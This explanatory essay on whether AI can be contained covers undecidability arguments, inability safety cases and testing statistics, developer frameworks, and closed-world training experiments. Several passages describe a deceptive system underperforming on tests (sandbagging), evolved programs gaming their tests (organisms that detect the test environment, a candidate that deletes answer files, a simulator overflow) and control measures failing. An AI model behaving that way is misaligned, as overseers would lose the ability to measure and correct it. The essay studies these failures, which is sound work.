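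4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. No procedure can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

A perfect controller would run harmless programs and block all others. It would need Harm to tell them apart, so it cannot exist either. To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that it can perform at least one harmful act.

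They also apply Rice's theorem, a more general result from 1953 about properties that some programs have and others lack, to conclude that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) states the theorem's scope more carefully, as covering properties that depend only on a program's inputs and outputs. Properties of the program's written form, such as whether it has at most 100 internal states, are decidable. A developer can always count a model's parameters, but no general method can determine its abilities from them.

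Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes an ordinary-looking program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸ but have no proof, so nobody can currently certify that the safe will stay shut.

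### Particular programs, time limits and refusals

The month after the proof appeared, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published a rebuttal, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but people usually want to know about a particular one. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey that regards powerful AI systems as uncontainable, acknowledges that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

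The assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any program was meant to close this gap. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that it would not need to run them to solve the problems people care about. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, and we do not call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. CSER also acknowledged that being decidable in theory does not make a complex AI system predictable in practice, and it regards unintended consequences as a large potential source of risk.

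*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) shows what the distinction means for neural networks. A standard network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and examine every output. The question is therefore decidable, but this method is infeasible even for 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of text, because it takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ runs. Melo and colleagues prefer to filter the outputs, replacing any that a judging program rejects with a harmless default. This works only if someone can write the judging program.

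They also explain how undecidability can return. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker is not guaranteed to stop, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent program that calls the model repeatedly can still run forever, even though each call stops. Shutting the agent down after a set number of steps makes the question decidable again.

Pérez-Acle calculates how long it takes to check a program that has a time limit. If the program may run for only T steps, a checker can run it in isolation for T steps to see whether it opens the safe. In the worst case, no checker that is always right can be much faster, because an adversary can write a program that gets the checker's verdict and then does the opposite. When Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on such programs, only the one that used its whole time budget was right, and the seven faster ones were wrong at every budget.

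Ordinary programs were much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% opened the safe. A test of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs that were 24 instructions long, the maximum, but a test of 128 steps or more missed none at any length. A trained AI is the product of a search for high scores, so random programs are a poor model of it and these percentages should not be applied to it. But they do show that we can't infer how common the worst case is from a proof about it.

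An operator can also refuse to run whatever cannot be checked. The perfect controller in the 2021 proof has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one, and the second requirement makes it impossible. A controller that blocks everything stops every harmful program but is useless. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper between these extremes can always decide correctly if there is a checkable set that includes every program it must admit and no harmful ones. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's core, works this way. It admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

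Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that people run billions of unverified programs every day without catastrophe. They doubt that a restricted system could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, because they think such work would require the state of the world as input. This claim about usefulness may be true, but it isn't part of their theorem. In an interview for the technology site Motherboard, Pearson (2016) raised the idea of using tests to reach some degree of certainty. Alfonseca replied that it would not be feasible to ensure that a superintelligent AI would never cause harm. The published paper allows for approximate answers with an arbitrarily small error rate, which might be enough for many decisions.

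Another reason not to treat undecidability as a sign of power is that nobody can certify even the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, which is a few lines long and can only do arithmetic. The proof also applies equally to programs written by hand, since it makes no reference to sandboxes or training. It limits what a checker can guarantee about all programs, but doesn't establish whether a given training environment produces strong or weak systems.

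### What ignorance of a limit shows

These arguments refute the common inference that a system must have little skill because it was trained in a sandbox and behaved harmlessly there. They don't justify concluding that a system has no limits because nobody knows of any. Some limits are certain without testing. No system can do better than chance at guessing a random password that has left no trace in anything it has learned or observed, and none can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses while following the rules.

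For skills where the question cannot be settled in this way, not having found a limit is evidence that none exists only to the extent that people have looked for one. Suppose that thorough testing would miss a real limit one time in ten. If it finds none, the odds that there is no limit, at least in the range tested, rise tenfold, because that result is certain if there is no limit and has a one-in-ten chance if there is one. If nobody has tested the system, people will know of no limit whether or not one exists, so the odds stay the same.

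## The case that limits can be measured and forecast

On the third view, people should test each system for limits rather than assume them or rule them out, and use the trend across tests to forecast how long any limit will last. For example, the developers of the building game could restate railway scheduling problems as arrangements of blocks, supply all the timetables, train the system further on solved examples and see whether it ever produces a workable schedule. If it falls far short, that is evidence of a skill limit, regardless of where the system was trained.

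Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation present evidence of this kind in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. Safety cases formally entered use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments that AI developers could use by comparing an AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk (inability), may be in jail (control) or may be someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). Failing that, the head of a reliable security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference).

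An inability argument has to hold even if the developer removes every restriction and publishes the model's parameters, so it concerns the system's knowledge and skill. Arguing that a capable system is safe because it is kept in a sandbox is a control argument, because it relies on limiting the system's effects. Developers often make inability arguments without stating them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that people make one whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

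### The premises of an inability argument

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Causing the harm requires certain abilities.
2. A system with those abilities could do certain test tasks.
3. The system fails those tasks even when testers try hard to bring out what it can do.
4. The gap between its measured ability and the dangerous level is wide enough to cover measurement error and later growth.

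If all four are true, the system cannot cause the harm.

To find out which abilities a harm requires, developers have to work out how someone would cause it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for cyberattacks. It divides the danger into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, a technical person who is not a security expert uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The paper calls for developers to test at least the risk models that are easiest to carry out, since an AI that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. This assumes that attacks that are easy for people are also easy for the AI, which may not be true of a machine whose strengths differ from ours.

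The list of risk models may also be incomplete. Clymer and colleagues expect red teams (people who look for ways to make a system cause harm) to miss some routes to harm, and ask that the teams be about as good at finding them as the likely attackers and the system itself. Goemans and colleagues would watch for new kinds of attack after release, rather than try to list them beforehand, and would take the system offline if necessary, which is impossible once copies of its parameters are public. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises an argument that an AI cannot do harm by scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals) unless it can act stealthily and is aware of its situation. Nobody had shown that every route to harm needs both, so the full safety case had to examine each route separately and add controls.

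Testers cannot safely ask a system to make a biological weapon, so they use proxy tasks. Clymer and colleagues suggest checking whether a system can open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A system that fails is unlikely to be able to support itself on the internet, though success does not necessarily make it dangerous. For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string of characters. They set the pass mark by measuring people of known skill, and the AI fails the safety test if it helps a non-expert perform at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. They warn that a company eager to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on.

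A test score is an imperfect guide to ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reviews several reasons, including models that have seen the questions in training, wrong answer keys, and large changes in score when the names in an arithmetic problem are altered. Errors that lower a score are more serious for an argument that a model lacks an ability, because a model that fails only because of a question's wording may seem safer than it is. Memorised answers raise the score and cause a false alarm instead. Kearns also found that combining results from many benchmarks with information about model size predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws (the regular relation between a model's size and its performance). Using many tests can therefore correct some of the errors in each, at least for the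 ordinary reasoning tasks that Kearns studied.

One success proves that a system can do a task, but a failure may only show that the testers didn't bring out the ability. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning the system on human demonstrations of the task, because they expect a little training to bring out an ability the system already has. This can fail if the system would use a different method from the demonstrators, if there are too few examples, or if an advanced system resists the training. Clymer and colleagues consider the technique's assumptions poorly understood. Goemans and colleagues propose improving the prompts, tools and training until further rounds bring little gain. Even then, a government with a private collection of software flaws might be able to do more with the model than the testers could.

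Elicitation is especially important for a system trained in a sandbox. If testers don't supply the facts a task requires, the system may fail because it lacks those facts rather than the skill, and the apparent limit will disappear when a user provides them.

The safety margin has to cover whatever the testers missed. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring it with a series of increasingly difficult tasks, ending with an unaided cyberattack on a real target. If the system can manage only an easy task, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that task and the attack. The margin must also allow for better tools and for anything the system learns after release. For example, a model that keeps training on its conversations might learn missing steps towards a biological weapon from hundreds of chats with biology professors.

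Each of the four premises adds some doubt. If each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%, leaving a 19% chance that the argument fails. The chance that the system is dangerous is smaller than that, because a system can be harmless even when the argument for its harmlessness is unsound.

The argument also weakens as systems improve. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the dangerous level, because doubts about the tests, the threshold and the system's honesty then matter more. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as potentially strong evidence that can be used now, but give it their lowest mark for scalability. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

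### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a system tries a dangerous task n times and never succeeds. Let p be its true chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

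p ≈ 3/n.

If a system fails all 100 attempts at a task, the upper bound on its true success rate is about 3%. A system with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so testers can reject that rate and anything higher at the usual 5% threshold. They cannot reject 2%, because a system with that rate would fail every time in about 13% of such tests.

A 3% success rate would give about 300 successes in 10,000 attempts, and a released model may receive far more attempts than its testers made. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a success. Even that result would not rule out a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts.

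The same method shows how much testing a stronger assurance would take. Suppose attackers will make m attempts, and the developer wants their chance of any success to be at most 5%. This requires (1 − p)ᵐ ≥ 0.95. Combining it with the equation for the testers' bound gives

n/m = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.

The testers therefore need about 58 failed attempts for every attempt they expect from attackers, or around 580,000 if they expect 10,000. Running that many is rarely practical when a task takes hours, which is one reason to measure how far a system falls short as well as how often it succeeds.

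The calculation is valid only under certain conditions:

- **Independent trials.** If testers run ten tasks ten times each, and the system either can or cannot do each task, they have learned little more than ten trials would have told them. The bound for ten trials is 26%.
- **Representative tasks.** The bound applies to the kind of task in the test. A hundred failures against one type of software say little about another type.
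- **The same elicitation.** An attacker with better tools or a larger computing budget faces a different p. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Security Institute about exactly this.
- **Full effort.** A system that deliberately underperforms can fail every trial, however large its real chance of success.

Running more trials cannot fix a violation of the last three conditions. A million low-effort attempts, for example, would give a very small bound, but only on the success rate at low effort.

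### How developers turn a measured level into safeguards

AI companies have built the inability argument into their rules for releasing models. They define levels of ability in advance and commit to particular safeguards if a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
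| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

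A High rating in any area requires tighter security. In biology and cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release. In cybersecurity, it further requires safeguards against the model itself before large-scale use inside the company. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified these safeguards and committed to halting further development until it had.

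OpenAI's process begins with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. The group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company tests versions of its models that almost never refuse requests, and treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on ability.

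In August 2026, OpenAI tested an unreleased model called Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had not classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, after more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore took precautions once it could no longer argue that the model lacked the ability, before anyone had shown that the model had it. This is a sensible way to treat uncertainty, because waiting for proof would have left a possibly dangerous model under weaker controls.

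However, the company that runs the tests also writes the thresholds and can change them. By August OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable protection, provided, among other conditions, that overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

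Other developers try to act before a model reaches the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security measures before models reach its critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added another kind of level, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. Acting early gives a developer some protection if a test underestimates a model's abilities.

### Andrew Ng and the time to respond

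Thresholds are useful only if developers notice a model approaching them. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI educator, is confident that they will. In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter recruited her three-year-old brother to send him to the wrong room. Ng overheard her instructions, and the boy overacted. He argues that AI will also learn to deceive gradually, and that people will notice well in advance and have plenty of time to stop it.

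Ng's evidence is that apparent jumps often come from how people score a model. Suppose a model has to enter a ten-digit code to open a lock, and gets each digit right independently. If its accuracy on each digit is 60%, it opens the lock in 0.6¹⁰ of attempts, or about 0.6%. At 90% accuracy, it succeeds about 35% of the time. A tester who counts only opened locks would probably see no successes in 100 attempts at the lower accuracy, and then what looks like a sudden ability, while one who counts correct digits would see steady improvement. Ng also points out that AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised the public after years of gradual progress. Researchers still dispute how many abrupt gains can be explained by scoring.

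In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed perplexity, a measure that changes gradually, as part of a shared industry standard. Perplexity is e raised to the power of a language model's loss. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and better predictions bring the figure closer to 1. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to set thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two weaknesses: laboratories cannot easily compare their figures, and perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't directly show whether a model can do a particular task,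 such as breaking into a bank.

Even if abilities do grow gradually, Ng's conclusion needs a further premise, that people can measure and respond faster than the abilities grow. Suppose ability rises by at most g points a month, testers measure it every t months with an error of up to e points, and new safeguards take r months to build. A developer who waits for the next test before starting work on safeguards needs a margin of at least

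e + g(t + r).

If growth is 5 points a month, tests run every two months, safeguards take four months to build and the error is 10 points, the margin must be at least 40 points. If growth doubles to 10 points a month, the margin must be at least 70. A developer with a 50-point margin would therefore have enough time only in the slower case, even if growth is perfectly smooth in both.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Less than 17 months later it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Its tests gave a warning before that rating, as Ng would expect, but the time was short given that OpenAI had not specified safeguards for the Critical level in 2025.

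Ng's confidence depends on people continuing to red-team and monitor their systems. This is a reasonable condition for most abilities, because getting better at chemistry does not make a chemistry test less accurate for a model. Deception is a harder case, because it can affect the tests themselves. Ng caught his children because they were bad at deceiving him, but a system that became good enough at it could keep its test scores low while its hidden abilities grew.

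## Does a small training world produce only small abilities?

Researchers have been evolving circuits and training game-playing programs in closed worlds for decades, mostly for reasons unrelated to containment. Their experiments are the best evidence on whether a system can become highly skilled in a world that contains very little. For each experiment, it matters what the researchers rewarded, which abilities appeared, and how well those abilities worked in conditions outside training.

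### Circuits that used more than their wiring

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a real chip that software can rewire. He used a corner of the chip with 100 cells, each able to perform a simple logical function and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits set the function and connections of every cell. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

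The circuit had no clock and no outside components for timing the tones. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than a single cycle of the waves the circuit had to tell apart. Many people thought the task was impossible.

Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from high-scoring parents, averaging about 2.7 random changes each. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone. By generation 3,500 the best circuit looked almost perfect, and its last stray pulses disappeared at around generation 4,100. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

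He then froze as many cells as he could without harming the circuit, and found that it needed 32 of the 100. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of them made the circuit perform much worse, even though no other cell used the result of its function. Thompson thought such cells were affecting their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit worked somewhat beyond its training conditions. It gave a steady, correct output for all tested frequencies above 4.5 kHz and below 1.6 kHz, though it had evolved on only two frequencies. It worked across the 10°C range of temperatures that had occurred during evolution, but made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening. When he moved the final population to a different region of the same chip, the previous best circuit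 lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

Thompson's measurements show that the circuit depended less on temperature than retellings of the experiment often suggest. He expected that a circuit might fail on a second chip, but he did not report testing one. People often say that the circuit worked only on one chip at one temperature, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) comes close to that version.

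*The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a stranger result from Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The circuits could use ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, but no capacitors, which engineers normally use to set the timing. In preliminary experiments, rewarding only the frequency and strength of an oscillation had failed. Ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

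Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to be steady enough during each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Nobody had given these circuits a receiver or intended them to receive anything.

Layzell's circuits also came to depend on other equipment in the room. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current was flowing to ground through it. Others stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones could change an oscillator's frequency by up to 30%. The circuits were unusual solutions, but some of them didn't work anywhere else.

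### Why ignored features became usable

Engineers treat the cells on Thompson's chip as logic gates that output 0 or 1. Each gate is a group of transistors that amplifies a signal so strongly that the output usually settles at one of two voltages. Designers follow rules that keep the gates working this way, such as making different parts of a circuit wait for a shared clock, because nobody can solve the equations for every interaction between pieces of metal and silicon. The silicon can also behave in many ways that the rules exclude.

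Thompson's score depended only on the output voltage, so it did not penalise circuits that broke these rules. A designer predicts a circuit's score from a simplified model of its behaviour, but selection acts on the score the real circuit gets. If the model leaves out an effect that raises the score, circuits that use the effect will leave more copies. The run tested about 250,000 circuits, so there were many chances for such an effect to turn up.

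A system can exploit a feature without knowing anything about it. Layzell's circuits had no concept of radio, but selection kept the ones that used radio signals because they scored higher.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation would have prevented their result. A simulation's programmer has to specify in advance how each stimulus affects each sensor, so a simulated circuit cannot develop a sense that nobody programmed. This supports the case for raising AI in simulated worlds. An ordinary processor would presumably hide most radio interference from a program too, since its makers designed it to give the same results regardless, but software also has features that people ignore.

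### Parasites in a virtual computer

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a world with no task in it, built by the biologist Thomas Ray. Tierra was a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Tierra occasionally flipped bits at random and removed old or faulty programs as the memory filled up. It did not score the programs against any goal, so the ones that left more copies became more common.

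Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind could arise from a single flipped bit. Tierran programs locate their own parts by searching for short patterns of 0s and 1s. In the original program, 1100 marked the start of the copying routine and 1110 marked the end of the program. Flipping the third symbol of 1100 turned it into 1110, so the search for the program's end stopped at the start of the copying routine. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produced offspring without a copying routine.

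Such offspring could not reproduce alone. But when one searched for a copying routine, the search continued past the end of its own code and could reach a neighbour's. Tierra stopped programs from overwriting each other but let them read and run each other's code, so the 45-instruction program could use the neighbour's routine to copy itself. It also needed fewer steps because it was shorter.

Other programs then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could get past at least one resistant type. Ray also found "hyper-parasites", whose copying routine changed any parasite that ran it. The routine replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's, so the parasite copied the hyper-parasite from then on. Later, programs evolved that could reproduce only next to similar neighbours, as did 27-instruction cheaters that sat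 between those neighbours and took control as it passed between them.

Ray had not designed any of these strategies. According to Lehman and colleagues, he expected to spend perhaps years adjusting the system before anything interesting happened, but a complex ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. However, all the strategies were ways of getting copied, and none gave a program any ability useful outside Tierra. The longest runs also changed little for long periods. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps before programs of about 400 to 800 instructions abruptly replaced them. Ray had not seen these larger programs give way to substantially larger ones.

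Ray ran his evolving programs on a simulated computer partly to contain them. He worried that programs evolving in a real machine's language could become viruses that would be hard to remove because their code kept changing. Tierran programs were only data to the real computer, and he thought they were no more dangerous than a text file. He chose this limit on their effects before he knew what would evolve, and it did not depend on the programs staying simple.

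### When the test is part of the world

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 accounts of surprising results from 90 submissions by digital evolution researchers. The organisers had asked for surprises, so the collection cannot show how common they are, but most of the accounts are first-hand.

Some AI systems trained in simulators and games have learned to exploit faults in them. In one project, evolved controllers had to stop a simulated aircraft gently as it landed on a ship. Some controllers applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. An evolution algorithm playing the video game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that made the game award a huge number of points, raising the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked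 on a different version, did not know about the fault.

In two other cases, programs affected parts of a computer that the experimenters had not thought of as part of the system's world. A program for five-in-a-row, played on an unlimited board, won by placing a piece extremely far away. Its opponents tried to store a board large enough to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. In an experiment on automatic program repair, candidates scored well if their output matched answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to it and its competitors.

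Disabling a tool did not always remove the ability either. Researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push a small box around. The algorithm found a way to hit the box at an angle that forced the gripper's fingers open, and the arm could then hold the box and carry it.

In another account, Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, which are evolving programs, cope with mutations without letting them get better at reproducing. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the new organism's reproduction rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the organism if it reproduced faster than its parent. The population's reproduction rate eventually rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when those inputs appeared, so they passed. When Ofria varied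 the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some of them passed by luck. He finally stopped the improvement by tracking each family line and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

These organisms were short programs with no awareness of being tested. They could evolve to behave differently in the test only because those that passed went on to reproduce outside it. A system trained entirely in a sandbox gets no such feedback from outside, so selection could not shape its behaviour in the sandbox in the same way. If developers test a system, release it and then train it further on its results after release, they provide that feedback.

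### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is the clearest case of high skill from a tiny training world. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained it, starting from random play, with the rules of the game but no human games or strategic advice.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. Before each move, a search program plays out many possible continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly. The search returns a revised set of probabilities, π, and AlphaZero picks its move from them. At the end of the game, the result z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

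l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those the search produced. The third keeps the parameters from growing too large, and c sets the strength of this penalty.

AlphaZero's search usually finds better moves than its network's first guess because it looks ahead. Training makes the network's first guess more like the result of the search. The next search then starts from better guesses and can find even better moves, which become the new training target. AlphaZero can repeat this cycle without any facts from outside the game.

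In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also independently found the 12 openings that people play most often. Although the training world was small, the training took a lot of computation. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games, which comes to 20,000 chip-hours in the first four hours.

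AlphaZero also learned shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture can play all three games, since game-specific programs had worked well for chess and shogi. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. The learning method needed almost no changes between games, but nothing in the results suggests that the chess-playing copy could play shogi. Whether people cite AlphaZero as a general or a narrow system usually depends on whether they mean the method or one of the trained copies.

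Samuel's checkers program and AlphaZero both learned to outplay the people who built them, but neither is evidence that a skill learned in one closed world will be useful in another.

### Hide-and-seek

Chess has fixed rules and few kinds of action. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) used a richer world with simulated physics in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but were not rewarded for doing so. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

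At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

The researchers thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent standing on a box could hold it and carry it along. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything.

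Baker and colleagues contrast this with training a single agent on a fixed task, which leaves the agent little to learn once it has solved the task. In hide-and-seek, each team's progress gives the other a new problem. A closed world can therefore keep producing challenges without new material. The number of objects in it is also a poor guide to how many strategies it allows.

The six stages did not appear under all conditions. When the researchers varied the layout less, fewer stages emerged, and sometimes the hiders learned to run away while using boxes as moving shields. Training runs that used too few examples in each update never reached ramp defence.

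Baker and colleagues also gave the trained agents a set of new tests, including navigation and building tasks. On some of these, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or finished with better results than agents that had not, but the differences were "not drastic". They concluded that much of what the agents had learned was hard to separate from hide-and-seek and adapt to other tasks. Box-riding would be especially hard to transfer, since it depends on a flaw in one simulator's physics.

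### Training across many worlds

These results don't show whether transfer is weak because the world is closed or because it contains only one game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional space that can generate a huge variety of games and landscapes. A program chose games that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability. The trained agents made progress on games they had not seen in training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

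Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) describes AdA, a DeepMind agent that could work out an unfamiliar task in the same kind of world over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. The new tasks shared their physics, objects and controls with the training tasks, so these results show transfer only to new problems within one family of worlds. Still, the agents never had access to the real world, and their skills were much less tied to a single game than those of the hide-and-seek agents.

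A learning method can also transfer to new environments. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh and colleagues (2025) used many simulated agents to find a rule for updating an agent's parameters. People normally write this rule by hand. Here, a second network produced targets for each agent's predictions and behaviour, and the researchers trained that network to increase the agents' reward. The resulting rule beat existing rules on a standard set of Atari video games. It also beat several leading hand-designed rules on benchmarks that had not been used to discover it.

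This matters for containment because the rule contains hardly any facts about a particular game, yet an agent that uses it can learn a new game quickly. A tester who examined only what the first agents could do in their own games would miss this. The new agents still have to be trained in the new games, so the rule does not give them skill directly.

### Language models and reinforcement learning

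Language models first train on human text, which is not a small world. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems. The model writes an attempt, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The program outputs only whether the answer is correct, so it adds very little outside information. Researchers disagree about whether this stage gives the model new skills or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do.

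Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the proportion of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied had mostly made the models choose good approaches more often, and had narrowed the range of approaches they tried.

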